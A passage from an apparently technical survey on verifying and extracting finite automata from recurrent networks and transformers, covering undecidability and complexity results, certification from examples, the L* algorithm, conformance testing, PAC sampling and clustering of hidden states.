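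The proof uses an automaton with one state and one letter, a. At each step the automaton writes another a with probability ½ and stops with probability ½. The network uses a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag, who showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine by storing the tape's contents in the digits of its hidden units' values. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the simulated machine halts, and then becomes 1. While the unit is 0, the network also writes another a with probability ½ and stops with probability ½. When the unit becomes 1, the probability of another a rises to ⅔. The network is therefore equivalent to the automaton if and only if the Turing machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. So no general method can certify that a recurrent network matches an automaton, even when the automaton has only one state.

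The same limit applies to two weaker goals. No algorithm can compute a distance between the network and the automaton, because a distance of zero means equality. No algorithm can decide whether the network gives some word accepted by a DFA a value above a chosen cut-off, either. If the DFA accepts the forbidden words, this amounts to deciding whether the network meets its specification, so checking the network directly, without extracting an automaton, does not avoid the problem.

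The results above do not assume that the network's probabilities sum to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that when they are known to, a program can decide whether any word's probabilities under the two models differ by more than a chosen amount c. It checks words until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each model. Every remaining word has probability at most c in both models, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than c.

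But a small distance of this kind is weak evidence of similar behaviour. Suppose two models each stop with probability 0.01 before every letter, and one writes only 0s while the other writes only 1s. They never produce the same nonempty word, yet no word's probabilities differ by more than 0.0099. A large disagreement can be spread over many long words, each too improbable to produce a large difference on its own.

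### The price of finite precision and bounded length

With a fixed number of bits for each hidden number, every question above can be decided by search, but there are usually far too many possible states for the search to be practical. Some questions also stay hard at very low precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether two models' probabilities for some word of bounded length differ by more than c, even for a network that needs only two bits for each weight and hidden value.

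In that proof, each n-bit word assigns true or false to the n variables of a logical formula. The network ignores its input and gives all words of the same length the same probability. The automaton gives a word of length n a higher probability the more clauses of the formula its assignment satisfies. The difference exceeds c only if some assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths on the same word. The proof does not show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton is equally hard. The kind of automaton matters even without a network. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that testing two automata for equality takes polynomial time if they are deterministic but is PSPACE-complete if they are nondeterministic.

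Limiting the length of the input makes the problem finite, even in exact arithmetic. There are 2^1001 − 1 words of up to 1,000 letters, but the counting network reaches only 501,501 pairs (x, y) on them, one for each combination of counts that sum to at most 1,000. A program could check the 1,002-state DFA against the network in well under a second by following these pairs.

In general, the computation needed depends on how large the limit is. For the one-letter language models above, Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking equality up to length m is EXP-hard when m is written in binary, so the worst case takes time exponential in the size of the problem's description. Twenty binary digits are enough to write an m of a million, and a hundred are enough for an m of about 10^30.

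*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) separates these cases for a simpler kind of recurrent network. The network repeatedly applies one fixed block of ReLU layers, each at most four units wide, to its own output, and reads no input after the start. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in one region reaches another region within T steps. If the running time may grow with T itself, the problem is NP-complete. A suitable starting point is short enough to write down, and running the network for T steps confirms it. If T is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, so even checking a proposed answer can take exponential time. Without a limit on T, it is undecidable. All three results hold at width 4, so keeping a network narrow is not enough to make verification easy.

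### Transformers with doubly exponential automata

Some transformers have a minimal automaton that is far too large to build. Bergsträßer and colleagues study unique hard-attention transformers. Every position in the word starts with a vector that encodes its letter. In each attention layer, a position scores every position it may attend to and copies the vector of the one with the highest score. A layer may restrict attention to earlier or to later positions, and it breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost candidate. Simple arithmetic and ReLU layers then combine the copied vector with the position's own. The transformer accepts or rejects the word based on the vector at the last position. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions instead of copying from one.

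The main theorem gives a family of languages, one for each n. A transformer whose size is polynomial in n recognises the n-th language, but the shortest word in that language has at least 2^(2^n) letters. A DFA that accepts at least one word must accept one with fewer letters than the DFA has states, because any longer accepted word revisits a state, and the letters read between the two visits can be removed. Every DFA for the n-th language therefore has more than 2^(2^n) states. For n = 5 that is over 4 billion, and for n = 10 it is over 10^308.

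The construction forces long words in two stages. In the first, the transformer accepts only words that list the values of a binary counter in order. With a four-bit counter, a word has the form 0000 s₁ # 0001 s₂ # … 1111 s₁₆ #, where each s is a symbol from a small set. At each #, the transformer copies the information at the previous # and checks that the counter has increased by one. It also checks that the counter starts at 0000 and ends at 1111. Every accepted word has 16 blocks of six letters, or 96 letters. An N-bit counter gives 2^N blocks, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with N.

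The second stage concatenates many such words and treats each as a row of a table with 2^N columns. Each symbol must fit with the symbol directly above it, which is one full row earlier in the word. Attention can find that symbol by its column number. If the counter bits are coded as +1 and −1, the dot product of two N-bit counters is N when they are equal and at most N − 2 otherwise. Positions with the same column number therefore score highest, and the rightmost of these is in the previous row.

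The transformer can check a complete record of a Turing machine's run, with one row for each step and one column for each tape cell, by comparing neighbouring rows. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts in binary on a tape of 2^n cells, from all 0s to all 1s. The count passes through 256 values when n = 3 (eight cells) and more than 4 billion when n = 5 (32 cells). The transformer accepts only complete and correct records, so every accepted word has at least 2^(2^n) rows. To check a row, the transformer can look back at the previous one, but a DFA reads the record once from left to right and would have to hold all 2^n cells of the previous row in its state.

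A recurrent network must also carry forward the information it needs, but it can spread that information over many hidden numbers. Its gap to the transformer is therefore only singly exponential, with a minimum of 2^n bits of hidden state. That minimum is 32 numbers of 32 bits for n = 10, and 32,768 such numbers for n = 20. The gap between transformers and automata is at most doubly exponential, because Bergsträßer and colleagues also give a general conversion. It turns a transformer into a temporal logic formula of at most exponential size, and a standard method then turns the formula into an automaton with at most one more exponential increase.

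Verification is correspondingly hard. For this model, deciding whether a transformer accepts any word (the emptiness problem) and deciding whether two transformers accept the same words are both EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case they need memory exponential in the transformer's size. Comparing a transformer with an automaton is at least as hard, because emptiness is a special case of it. If every layer looks only at earlier positions and settles ties in favour of the leftmost, the emptiness problem drops to NEXP, which allows exponential time for checking a proposed answer. The transformer in the proof does not meet this restriction, because it relies on the rightmost match to find the most recent row.

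These theorems describe hand-built transformers that maintain enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues say there is mixed evidence on whether training can produce such compact transformers, and they propose looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters and are easier to verify. They leave the size comparison for softmax transformers to future work. A trained transformer may well have a small minimal automaton, but its architecture alone gives no useful bound on the number of states.

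As with recurrent networks, a length limit makes the problem finite. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers transformers with two attention layers and finite arithmetic, whose inputs are the words of bounded length that a given DFA accepts. Deciding whether such a transformer never produces a certain output on these inputs is co-NP-complete when the running time may grow with the length limit. Any word that produces the output is a proof that it occurs, which can be checked quickly by running the transformer, but no short proof that the output never occurs is known to work in every case. The same paper reports a result by Sälzer and colleagues that without a length limit, emptiness is undecidable for two-layer softmax transformers that use neither masks nor position information.

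### Certification from labelled examples

A tester who cannot read a network's weights has to rely on its outputs. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many outputs are enough. Their certificate is a set of inputs with the target function's outputs. It certifies the target within a class of functions if no other function in the class gives the same outputs on those inputs. The number of examples needed depends on the class as well as the target.

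Suppose a two-state DFA accepts binary words with an even number of 1s. If the tester knows that the unknown machine has at most two states, the seven words of up to two letters are enough to check it, by the m + n − 2 bound. If the machine may have up to 23 states, a certificate needs at least 1,048,576 words. This is because, for any word w of 20 letters, a 23-state DFA can give the wrong answer on w and the right answer on every other word. It uses 21 states to follow w and the original two states for all words that leave that path. There are 1,048,576 such words, each with its own faulty DFA, and each labelled word in the certificate exposes at most one of these DFAs. The same argument gives a lower bound on the size of test suites that are complete for all automata up to a given number of states.

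Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that a much smaller enlargement is enough for some models. A threshold circuit is a network of gates that each output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a fixed value. If such a circuit computes a function on n bits with s gates and a depth of at least two, then every certificate for that function within the class of circuits with s + 1 gates and the same depth contains all 2^n inputs. The extra gate detects one particular input and is connected to the output gate with a weight large enough to override everything else. This gives one faulty circuit for each input, again with errors that never overlap.

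Some of these functions are easy to certify before the extra gate is allowed. In any finite class, the tester can pick an input on which the remaining functions disagree, keep the smaller group, and repeat until one function is left. The inputs picked form a certificate for that function. Their number is at most log₂ of the class size, rounded up, which is polynomial in n for circuits with polynomially many gates. Allowing one more gate can therefore increase the size of the same function's certificate from polynomial to exponential. A similar theorem holds for transformers whose attention averages over all positions with the highest score, where the larger class allows one more attention head in the last layer and six more coordinates in each position's vector.

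A certificate that allows only a polynomial number of wrong inputs still has exponential size. If errors are allowed on a fixed fraction ε of all inputs, a certificate of polynomial size exists, but the number of permitted errors grows exponentially with the number of input bits, as it does under PAC guarantees. With 50 input bits and ε = 0.001, a function can pass and still be wrong on about 10^12 inputs.

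The faulty circuits in these proofs are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also examined trained transformers. They trained 150 models for each of three number lengths to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, with extra supervision on the carries and intermediate sums. Each model then had to pass two checks without error, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For every pair, the model was tested on the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped. On a larger held-out test set, 1 of the 150 models for 8-bit numbers made errors, as did 10 of the 150 for 10-bit numbers and 44 of the 150 for 12-bit numbers.

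The errors were rare and mostly fell on different inputs. The ten faulty 10-bit models had a median of five errors each, and no two failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but a tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so. Sampling only correct sums and flips of the three highest bits helps, although one faulty 12-bit model makes no errors on those inputs.

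These results partly answer the objection that worst-case functions do not resemble trained networks. Trained models can have sparse errors that rarely overlap, like the functions in the proofs. But 140 of the 150 models for 10-bit numbers made no errors on the test set, and the experiment covers only one task at small sizes. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training narrows the range of likely functions enough to make certification easier.

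The lower bounds also apply only to testers who see nothing but inputs and outputs. Proving an inductive invariant from the weights or hidden states does not require testing every input, though it may be hard for other reasons.

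## Experiments that query the network as a black box

Running a network on chosen words can refute a proposed automaton but cannot, without further information about the network, prove it right. It is still a good way to find a candidate. Many extraction methods do this with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one word and records whether it accepts. An equivalence query tests a proposed DFA and returns either "yes" or a counterexample, a word on which the DFA and the network differ.

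### How L* builds an automaton

L* keeps its results in an observation table. Each row belongs to a word and each column to a continuation, and the cell records whether the network accepts the word followed by the continuation. The words in the upper part stand for states. The lower part contains each of those words extended by one letter, which gives the transitions. Two words with identical rows count as the same state until a new column separates them.

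Suppose a network accepts exactly the binary words in which the number of 1s is a multiple of 3. L* then runs as follows:

1. The table starts with the empty word as its only upper row and its only column. The lower rows are 0 and 1. The network accepts the empty word and 0, and rejects 1.
2. A table is closed if every lower row matches an upper row. The row for 1 has no match, so the letter 1 has no state to lead to. L* moves 1 to the upper part and adds 10 and 11 below. The network rejects both, so they match the row for 1 and the table is closed.
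3. L* turns each distinct upper row into a state of a hypothesis. Here there are two, an accepting state for the empty word and a rejecting state for 1. The letter 0 changes neither, and the letter 1 leads to the rejecting state from both. This DFA accepts the words that contain no 1.
4. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 111, which the network accepts and the DFA rejects. L* adds 111 and its prefixes to the upper part.
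5. A table is consistent if upper words with matching rows still match after any further letter. The network rejects both 1 and 11, so their rows match. With another 1 they become 11, which it rejects, and 111, which it accepts. L* adds the continuation 1 as a column, and the two rows separate.
6. The table is now closed and consistent, and it has three distinct upper rows. The resulting three-state DFA is correct, so the second equivalence query returns "yes".

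| Part | Word | Empty continuation | Continuation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty word | accept | reject |
| Upper | 1 | reject | reject |
| Upper | 11 | reject | accept |
| Upper | 111 | accept | reject |
| Lower | 0 | accept | reject |
| Lower | 10 | reject | reject |
| Lower | 110 | reject | accept |
| Lower | 1110 | accept | reject |
| Lower | 1111 | reject | reject |

*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes a variant of L* by Rivest and Schapire that has become the usual implementation. It uses binary search on the counterexample to find one continuation that separates two words the hypothesis had put in the same state, and adds that continuation as a column instead of adding every prefix of the counterexample. For 111, the search finds the continuation 1 directly. With this variant, no two upper rows are ever the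 same, so the algorithm can skip the consistency check.

Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so if the network's minimal automaton has n states, L* produces at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses before the right one.

### What the table proves

Any two states of a hypothesis have different rows in the table, so the network's outputs for them differ in at least one column. By the lower-bound half of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, every DFA that reproduces the table has at least as many states as the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore the smallest DFA that fits the outputs seen so far. The table is also a certificate, of the kind Kupferman and colleagues describe, that no DFA with fewer states matches the network. This holds even if the equivalence query works badly.

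The upper bound has no such support. On the toy network with the shrinking number, L* needs only five runs (the empty word, 0, 1, 10 and 11) to reach the two-state machine with Even and Odd. Those runs prove that the network's minimal automaton has at least two states, but it has 36. L* would stop at two states if the equivalence query returned "yes". If the query instead returned a 1 followed by thirty-five 0s, L* would add 34 columns to restore consistency and then propose the correct 36-state machine.

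The second claim, that the network behaves as the automaton does, depends entirely on the equivalence query. No algorithm can answer this query correctly for every recurrent network in exact arithmetic, and at finite precision the search is usually too large. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the query, and what an extracted automaton certifies depends on the substitute used.

### Comparison with an abstraction of the hidden states

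As far as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav knew, their *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) was the first work to apply exact learning to a trained recurrent network. Their membership queries use only the network's outputs, but their equivalence queries use its hidden states. A program divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats each region as a state of a second automaton. It takes each state's output and transitions from the first vector it reaches in that region, and it explores this automaton alongside the hypothesis from L*.

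If the two automata disagree on a word, at least one is wrong about the network, and the program runs the network on that word to find out which. If the hypothesis is wrong, the program returns the word to L* as a counterexample. If the region automaton is wrong, some region contains vectors that behave differently, and the program splits it. Most splits add exactly one region and use a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. The first split instead cuts along several coordinates at once, ten in the experiments, to keep the search from ending too early on a tiny automaton. The program answers "yes" once the two automata agree.

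Every counterexample from this method is genuine, because the program has run the network on it. A "yes" is weaker evidence because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, the two automata can agree without either matching the network.

For the toy network, the region automaton and the hypothesis are both wrong. The first split falls at ½, halfway between the hidden states 0 and 1. The region below ½ accepts and corresponds to Even, and the region from ½ upwards rejects and corresponds to Odd. From h = 1, the letter 0 leads to 0.98, which is in the same region. The program has already explored that region from h = 1, so it stops before reaching 0.493, the value at which the network changes its output. The region automaton and the hypothesis are therefore the same two-state machine, and the method returns it.

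Weiss and colleagues tested two recurrent designs, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM), in which learned gates control how much of the old hidden state the network keeps. They trained every network to 100% accuracy on its training set and kept only those that scored at least 99.9% on a separate set of words of up to 28 letters. Seven of the networks had learned the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark from 1982 of small regular languages, the largest of which needs a five-state DFA. The method returned the target automaton for all seven, in under two seconds each. For networks trained on random ten-state DFAs, most extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, but one had 155. An older method, which divides each coordinate of the hidden state into two equal intervals, did not finish on the random-DFA networks in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

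A harder test used balanced parentheses, a non-regular language, over an alphabet of the 26 letters and two brackets. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 words nested up to 11 deep, then ran L* for 400 seconds with each of two equivalence queries. Each DFA that L* produced handled nesting to some fixed depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Extraction reached depth 8 for both networks when the equivalence query used the region automaton, but only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM when it used random words.

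Near the end of the GRU run, the program returned an unbalanced word that the network accepted. The network had made no mistakes on its training set, and random sampling had found none. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was further from its target. It scored 100% on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, yet within seconds the program found that it accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds.

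Extraction produced no usable automaton from the email network. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next attempt ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores. In a later extended version of the paper, Weiss, Yahav and Goldberg write that recurrent networks are unlikely in practice to generalise exactly to the language behind their training data. For these networks, extraction was useful for the counterexamples it produced. A counterexample shows only that the network and the hypothesis disagree on a word, but if the network misclassifies that word, as it did "25.net", the word is enough to prove that the network departs from its specification. Others have kept the scheme but divided the hidden space differently. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud,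 for example, use hyperplanes.

### Random sampling with a PAC guarantee

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query draws random words and answers "yes" if the network and the hypothesis agree on all of them. For one automaton fixed in advance, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) words are enough for a PAC guarantee. But L* constructs its hypotheses as it runs and may test dozens of them, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck.

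The remedy is to make later tests stricter. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use this sample size for the i-th equivalence query:

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the distribution, n independent samples all miss the errors with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Setting n to n(i) makes this last bound δ/2^i. Over all queries these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ, so the guarantee covers the whole run, however many hypotheses L* produces.

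With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 100 × (ln 20 + ln 2) ≈ 368.9 samples, which rounds up to 369. Each later query needs about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 993. These numbers are small, and they do not depend on the size of the network or of its minimal automaton.

Random tests establish only what the PAC guarantee states, that the automaton probably agrees with the network on most words drawn from the same distribution. Random words averaging 99 letters almost never separate the toy network from the two-state machine, and a sample of 369 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of including one that does. The same weakness appears with a network trained on balanced parentheses. Only one of the 481,890,304 six-letter words over the 28 symbols nests three deep, and Weiss and colleagues' random sampler drew at most 1,000 words of each length. A DFA that fails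 from depth 3 onwards can pass such a test and satisfy a PAC guarantee for uniformly drawn words, even though the network was supposed to learn deep nesting.

### Conformance testing

Engineers face the same problem when they check a device against its design without access to its circuits. Their methods, known as conformance testing, choose words according to the structure of the hypothesis. The strongest methods produce a complete test suite, a finite set of words that proves equality provided the device has at most a stated number of states. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found the classic construction, now called the W-method, in the 1970s.

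The W-method needs a hypothesis with n states and an upper limit m on the number of states in the network's minimal automaton. Each test joins three parts:

1. a word that reaches some state of the hypothesis, followed by one more letter, so that the tests between them use every transition;
2. any word of up to m − n letters;
3. a word from a set W that contains, for every two states of the hypothesis, a word that distinguishes them.

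If m = n, the middle part is empty, and the first and third parts check that every transition leads to the right state. The middle part covers states that the network has and the hypothesis lacks. A test may have to pass through all m − n extra states to reach a hidden fault, and without the network's transition table the tester has to try every possible middle part.

For the toy network and the two-state machine, the right limit is m = 36. The middle part then consists of all words of up to 34 letters, and the suite contains about 103 billion words. Exactly one of them, the 1 followed by thirty-five 0s, exposes the difference, and a suite with m = 35 would omit it. At a million words per second, the full suite takes a little over a day. Allowing ten more states multiplies the number of words by 1,024 and increases the time to more than three years.

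The tester also needs a value for m. Muškardin warns against taking it from the specification, because faults add states, as learning experiments on a messaging protocol found. A system that is supposed to have ten states may therefore have more. The warning is even more important for a trained network, because nobody designed it state by state. A network trained on a ten-state language may have a minimal automaton with ten states or with thousands. The network's number format gives a safe limit on the number of states, but that limit, like the m + n − 2 bound, is far too large to use.

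A completed suite therefore proves that the network agrees with the automaton on every word, provided the network has at most m inequivalent states. Removing this condition requires analysing the network itself to bound its number of states.

Practical conformance testing keeps the structure of the tests but gives up completeness. In one common version, each test goes to a chosen state of the hypothesis, continues with random letters and ends with a random word from W. The tests cover every state, including those that random words seldom reach. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, applied conformance testing to networks they had not trained, in the TAYSIR competition. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, describe it as an online challenge to extract simpler models from networks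 trained on artificial languages or real data.

The entry won first place, and its most informative results came from networks where stronger testing changed the answer. For one network, extraction gave an eight-state DFA with 100% accuracy. A stronger equivalence test then gave a ten-state DFA, so the first automaton had been wrong on words outside the set used to measure accuracy. For another network, an 18-state DFA had an error rate of 0.0002% on validation words that the competitors had not seen. Stronger testing still found many counterexamples, and the hypothesis grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the 18-state DFA describes the language behind the training data and that the network does not follow that language on every word.

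If they are right, the smaller automaton better describes what the network was trained to do, but it is a worse certificate of what the network does. This difference has little effect on measured accuracy.

Other networks in the competition had no small automaton. For one network, a DFA with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12%, and a DFA with 7,708 states still had an error rate of 0.075%. Muškardin and colleagues think that network's language may not be regular. On another network, L* found no structure, and longer runs did not improve accuracy.

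Starting tests from every state would not help find the toy network's fault. Reaching the fault from Odd takes thirty-five 0s in a row, which random letters produce about once in 34 billion tries. Such tests help when a fault lies near a state that is hard to reach, but Odd is easy to reach and the fault is far from it.

### Automata from transformers

L* needs only accept-or-reject answers, so it can be applied to transformers without change. The region automaton of Weiss and colleagues cannot, because it needs a hidden vector that the network carries from letter to letter. *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the transformer's final-layer vector at each position in place of that hidden vector, and extracts Moore machines. Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 words of length 32 from each of several small languages.

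In the first experiment, the transformers learned from valid words only and predicted, at each position, which symbols could come next. One of the languages was (01)*, the words that repeat 01 any number of times. Its target machine has three states, one of which is a dead end for words that have already broken the pattern. All three transformers trained on this language scored perfectly on valid words of about 100 letters, but the machines extracted from them had only two states and lacked the dead end. Valid words never lead there, so the training data did not determine what the transformers should do after an error. On random words of around 100 letters, the two-state machine agreed almost perfectly with the transformers while the target machine did not, so extraction revealed a difference between the transformers and the specification that tests on valid words had missed.

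The words of even length over a single letter gave the opposite result. The extracted machine was exactly the two-state target, so it met the specification, but it did not match the transformers on longer words. Adriaensen and Maene measured the agreement by an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. The score was 1.000 on words of about 10 letters, 0.882 at about 100 and 0.785 at about 1,000. A predictor that called every symbol valid would score 0.889 against the same machine at the greatest length. L* had stopped because its equivalence query found no counterexample.

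Adriaensen and Maene traced some failures on long words to softmax attention, which averages over the word, so the influence of any one letter tends to shrink as the word grows. A transformer trained to recognise words made only of 1s failed on a 0 followed by enough 1s, because the 0 no longer had enough weight to change the output. The toy network has the same fault, since a stored 1 fades over a run of 0s, but in the transformer it arose through training.

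Encoder-only transformers read the whole word at once, so they have no clear sequence of states from letter to letter. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) adapts extraction methods for recurrent networks to these models. It treats the transformer as a black box that simulates a "deterministic continuous state automaton", and combines L* with an abstraction based on the transformer's representations to extract a DFA. A proof that the DFA matches the continuous automaton would certify the transformer only if the transformer also matches that automaton.

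### Probabilities in place of accept and reject

A language model gives each next symbol a probability, and two prefixes seldom lead to exactly the same probabilities. If L* required an exact match, it would create a new state for almost every word. In their competition entry, Muškardin and colleagues sorted the networks' outputs on the validation words, divided them into between 10 and 200 groups and used the group as the output of a Moore machine. The machines had between 55 and 1,412 states, and their mean squared error was below 2 × 10⁻⁷ on all ten networks. An error this small may not show that a machine is accurate if the outputs are probabilities of whole words, since these are usually tiny. If every true value were below 0.0001, a machine that always output 0 would have an error below 10⁻⁸.

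A weighted automaton attaches a probability to each transition and describes a distribution over words. In 2019 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* to such automata in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*. The cells of the algorithm's observation table hold probabilities, and two rows match if all their corresponding entries differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

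The Myhill–Nerode argument does not apply directly when probabilities only have to match within a tolerance. For example, a model might give the same next symbol probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 after three different prefixes. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first prefix matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. Matching is therefore not an equivalence relation, and there are two equally good ways to merge the prefixes into two states. The number of states depends on the tolerance and on how the algorithm groups the rows, whereas for a DFA it depends only on the model.

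### Tree automata for nested languages

No DFA can recognise the language of balanced brackets, but L* can learn it if it works on trees. In a visibly pushdown language, each letter always opens a bracket, always closes one or never does either, so the letters alone determine the nesting. A well-matched word then corresponds to a tree, in which each opening letter has one branch for what it encloses and another for its closing letter and the rest of the word. A tree automaton reads this tree from the leaves upwards and assigns a state to each node. It needs only finitely many states, however deeply the words nest, because the tree represents the nesting.

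An earlier method learned such languages from recurrent networks and answered its equivalence queries by searching the hidden states. Da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with random trees and the PAC rule above, so the method could also be used on transformers. They also noticed that the earlier method answered membership queries with "reject", without running the network, whenever a tree did not correspond to a well-matched word. It could therefore never detect that a network accepts unbalanced words.

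Da Silva and Yovine tested both policies on a transformer trained on balanced brackets of one kind. With the restriction, L* stopped after 136 membership queries at a tree automaton with two states, which translated into exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. In a separate check of 78 unbalanced cases that the method had skipped, the transformer accepted 33. When the learner was allowed to use the transformer's answers about unbalanced words, the tree automaton grew to 53 states. The transformer accepted in 9,535 of 12,001 queries about such words.

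The PAC guarantee for the two-state result was sound for the function under test. That function was hard-coded to reject every unbalanced word, so the guarantee gave no information about the transformer's behaviour on those words. On 15 targets that were visibly pushdown languages, the two policies gave identical results, and all 24,228 queries about unbalanced words returned "reject".

Unlike the regular languages that DFAs recognise, visibly pushdown languages have no unique minimal automaton in general, as da Silva and Yovine note. Many of the 259 grammar rules from their 53-state automaton were unreachable or duplicates, and the two researchers left reducing the grammar to future work.

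### Testing a model against a known automaton

When the true automaton is known, a model can be tested against it without extracting one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned the Myhill–Nerode theorem into such tests for language models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its symbols a probability above a threshold. A compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state of the true automaton and checks that the model accepts the same continuations after both. A distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states and compares the shortest continuations that separate them in the model with those that separate them in the automaton.

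One of their models was trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. In the corresponding automaton, each state is an intersection together with a destination. The model almost always proposed a legal next turn, but it often failed the compression tests, since two routes to the same state could lead it to accept different onward directions. Most turns are legal at most intersections, and the differences appear only over longer sequences of turns, so a model can pass a test of single turns while keeping poor track of where it is.

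A failed compression test is a definite refutation because it produces a continuation that the model accepts after one prefix but not after the other. A pass is more limited evidence, since it covers only the prefixes and continuations that were sampled.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed this with *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which tests how a model extends what it has learned to new tasks. They adapt the model to small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, then check whether it treats inputs with the same state alike. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to group positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. In partition refinement, these groups are the blocks after one round, before longer continuations split them.

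## Experiments that read the network's hidden states

L*, which Weiss and colleagues applied to recurrent networks, builds an automaton from the network's outputs. A researcher who has the network's weights can also record its hidden vector after every letter and build the automaton's states from these vectors. The recordings provide evidence, which outputs alone cannot, about whether a network that agrees with an automaton has one internal state for each of the automaton's states or reaches the same answers with a quite different internal organisation.

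### Automata built from hidden vectors

Early methods divided the space of hidden vectors into boxes. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and colleagues split the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. With two intervals that meet at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls in the box labelled 100. A search from the start vector tried every letter from each new box and recorded which box came next. With two intervals per unit, each added unit doubles the number of possible boxes, so 30 units allow more than a billion.

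Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used clusters instead of boxes:

1. Run the network on many words and record the hidden vector after each letter.
2. Sort the vectors into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the cluster with the nearest average.
3. For each cluster and letter, count the clusters that come next and keep only the most frequent one as the transition.
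4. Minimise the resulting DFA.

Ten networks were trained on each of the seven Tomita grammars, with words of 3 to 15 letters. A DFA was extracted from each network for every K from 3 to 15, which made 130 extractions per grammar. An extraction succeeded if the DFA classified every word in a test set correctly. The success rate was 100% for grammar 1, 50% for grammar 3 and 75% on average.

Most failures came from small values of K. The DFAs extracted for grammar 3 needed six states, one more than the grammar itself, because the training data contained no words shorter than three letters and the networks had also learned this limit. K-means with three, four or five clusters could not produce six states.

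This measure of success compares the extracted DFA with the grammar, not with the network. The DFA and the network disagreed on long words for grammar 4, which consists of the words that do not contain 000. After 40 passes through the training data, the network classified all the short test words correctly, and the extracted DFA was correct too. On 100,000 words of 200 letters, the DFA was still correct on every word, but the network was correct on only about 1%. (The paper's table labels these figures as errors, but its text treats 1.0 as perfect accuracy.) Almost every random word of that length contains 000, so the network must have accepted nearly all the words it should have rejected.

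Wang and colleagues present such cases as an advantage because the DFA handles long words better than the network it came from. In the same results, however, the DFA misdescribes the network's behaviour on 99% of those words, which makes it a very poor certificate.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, build an automaton by merging states, so they don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. Their method starts with a prefix tree, which has one state for each prefix of the sample words. For example, the words aa and ab give four states, one each for the empty word, a, aa and ab. Each state stores the network's answer and hidden vector for its prefix. The program merges two states if their answers match and the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 1 − κ. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction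 and 0 for vectors at right angles. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can classify words outside the sample. The program then minimises the automaton in the usual way.

Merrill and Tsilivis extracted DFAs from networks with 100 hidden units, using κ = 0.01 and 300 sample words of ten letters, and tested them on 1,000 words of up to 50 letters. They repeated this with five different samples for each Tomita grammar. They found the correct DFA every time for grammars 1 to 6 and three times out of five for grammar 7, where the average accuracy was 99.62%. K-means with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six grammars, but on grammar 7 it returned a one-state machine with 57% accuracy.

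For grammar 2, whose words repeat ab any number of times, a threshold of κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left a DFA that accepted only the empty word. A very strict threshold gave a correct DFA with many redundant states, and minimisation then reduced it to two states.

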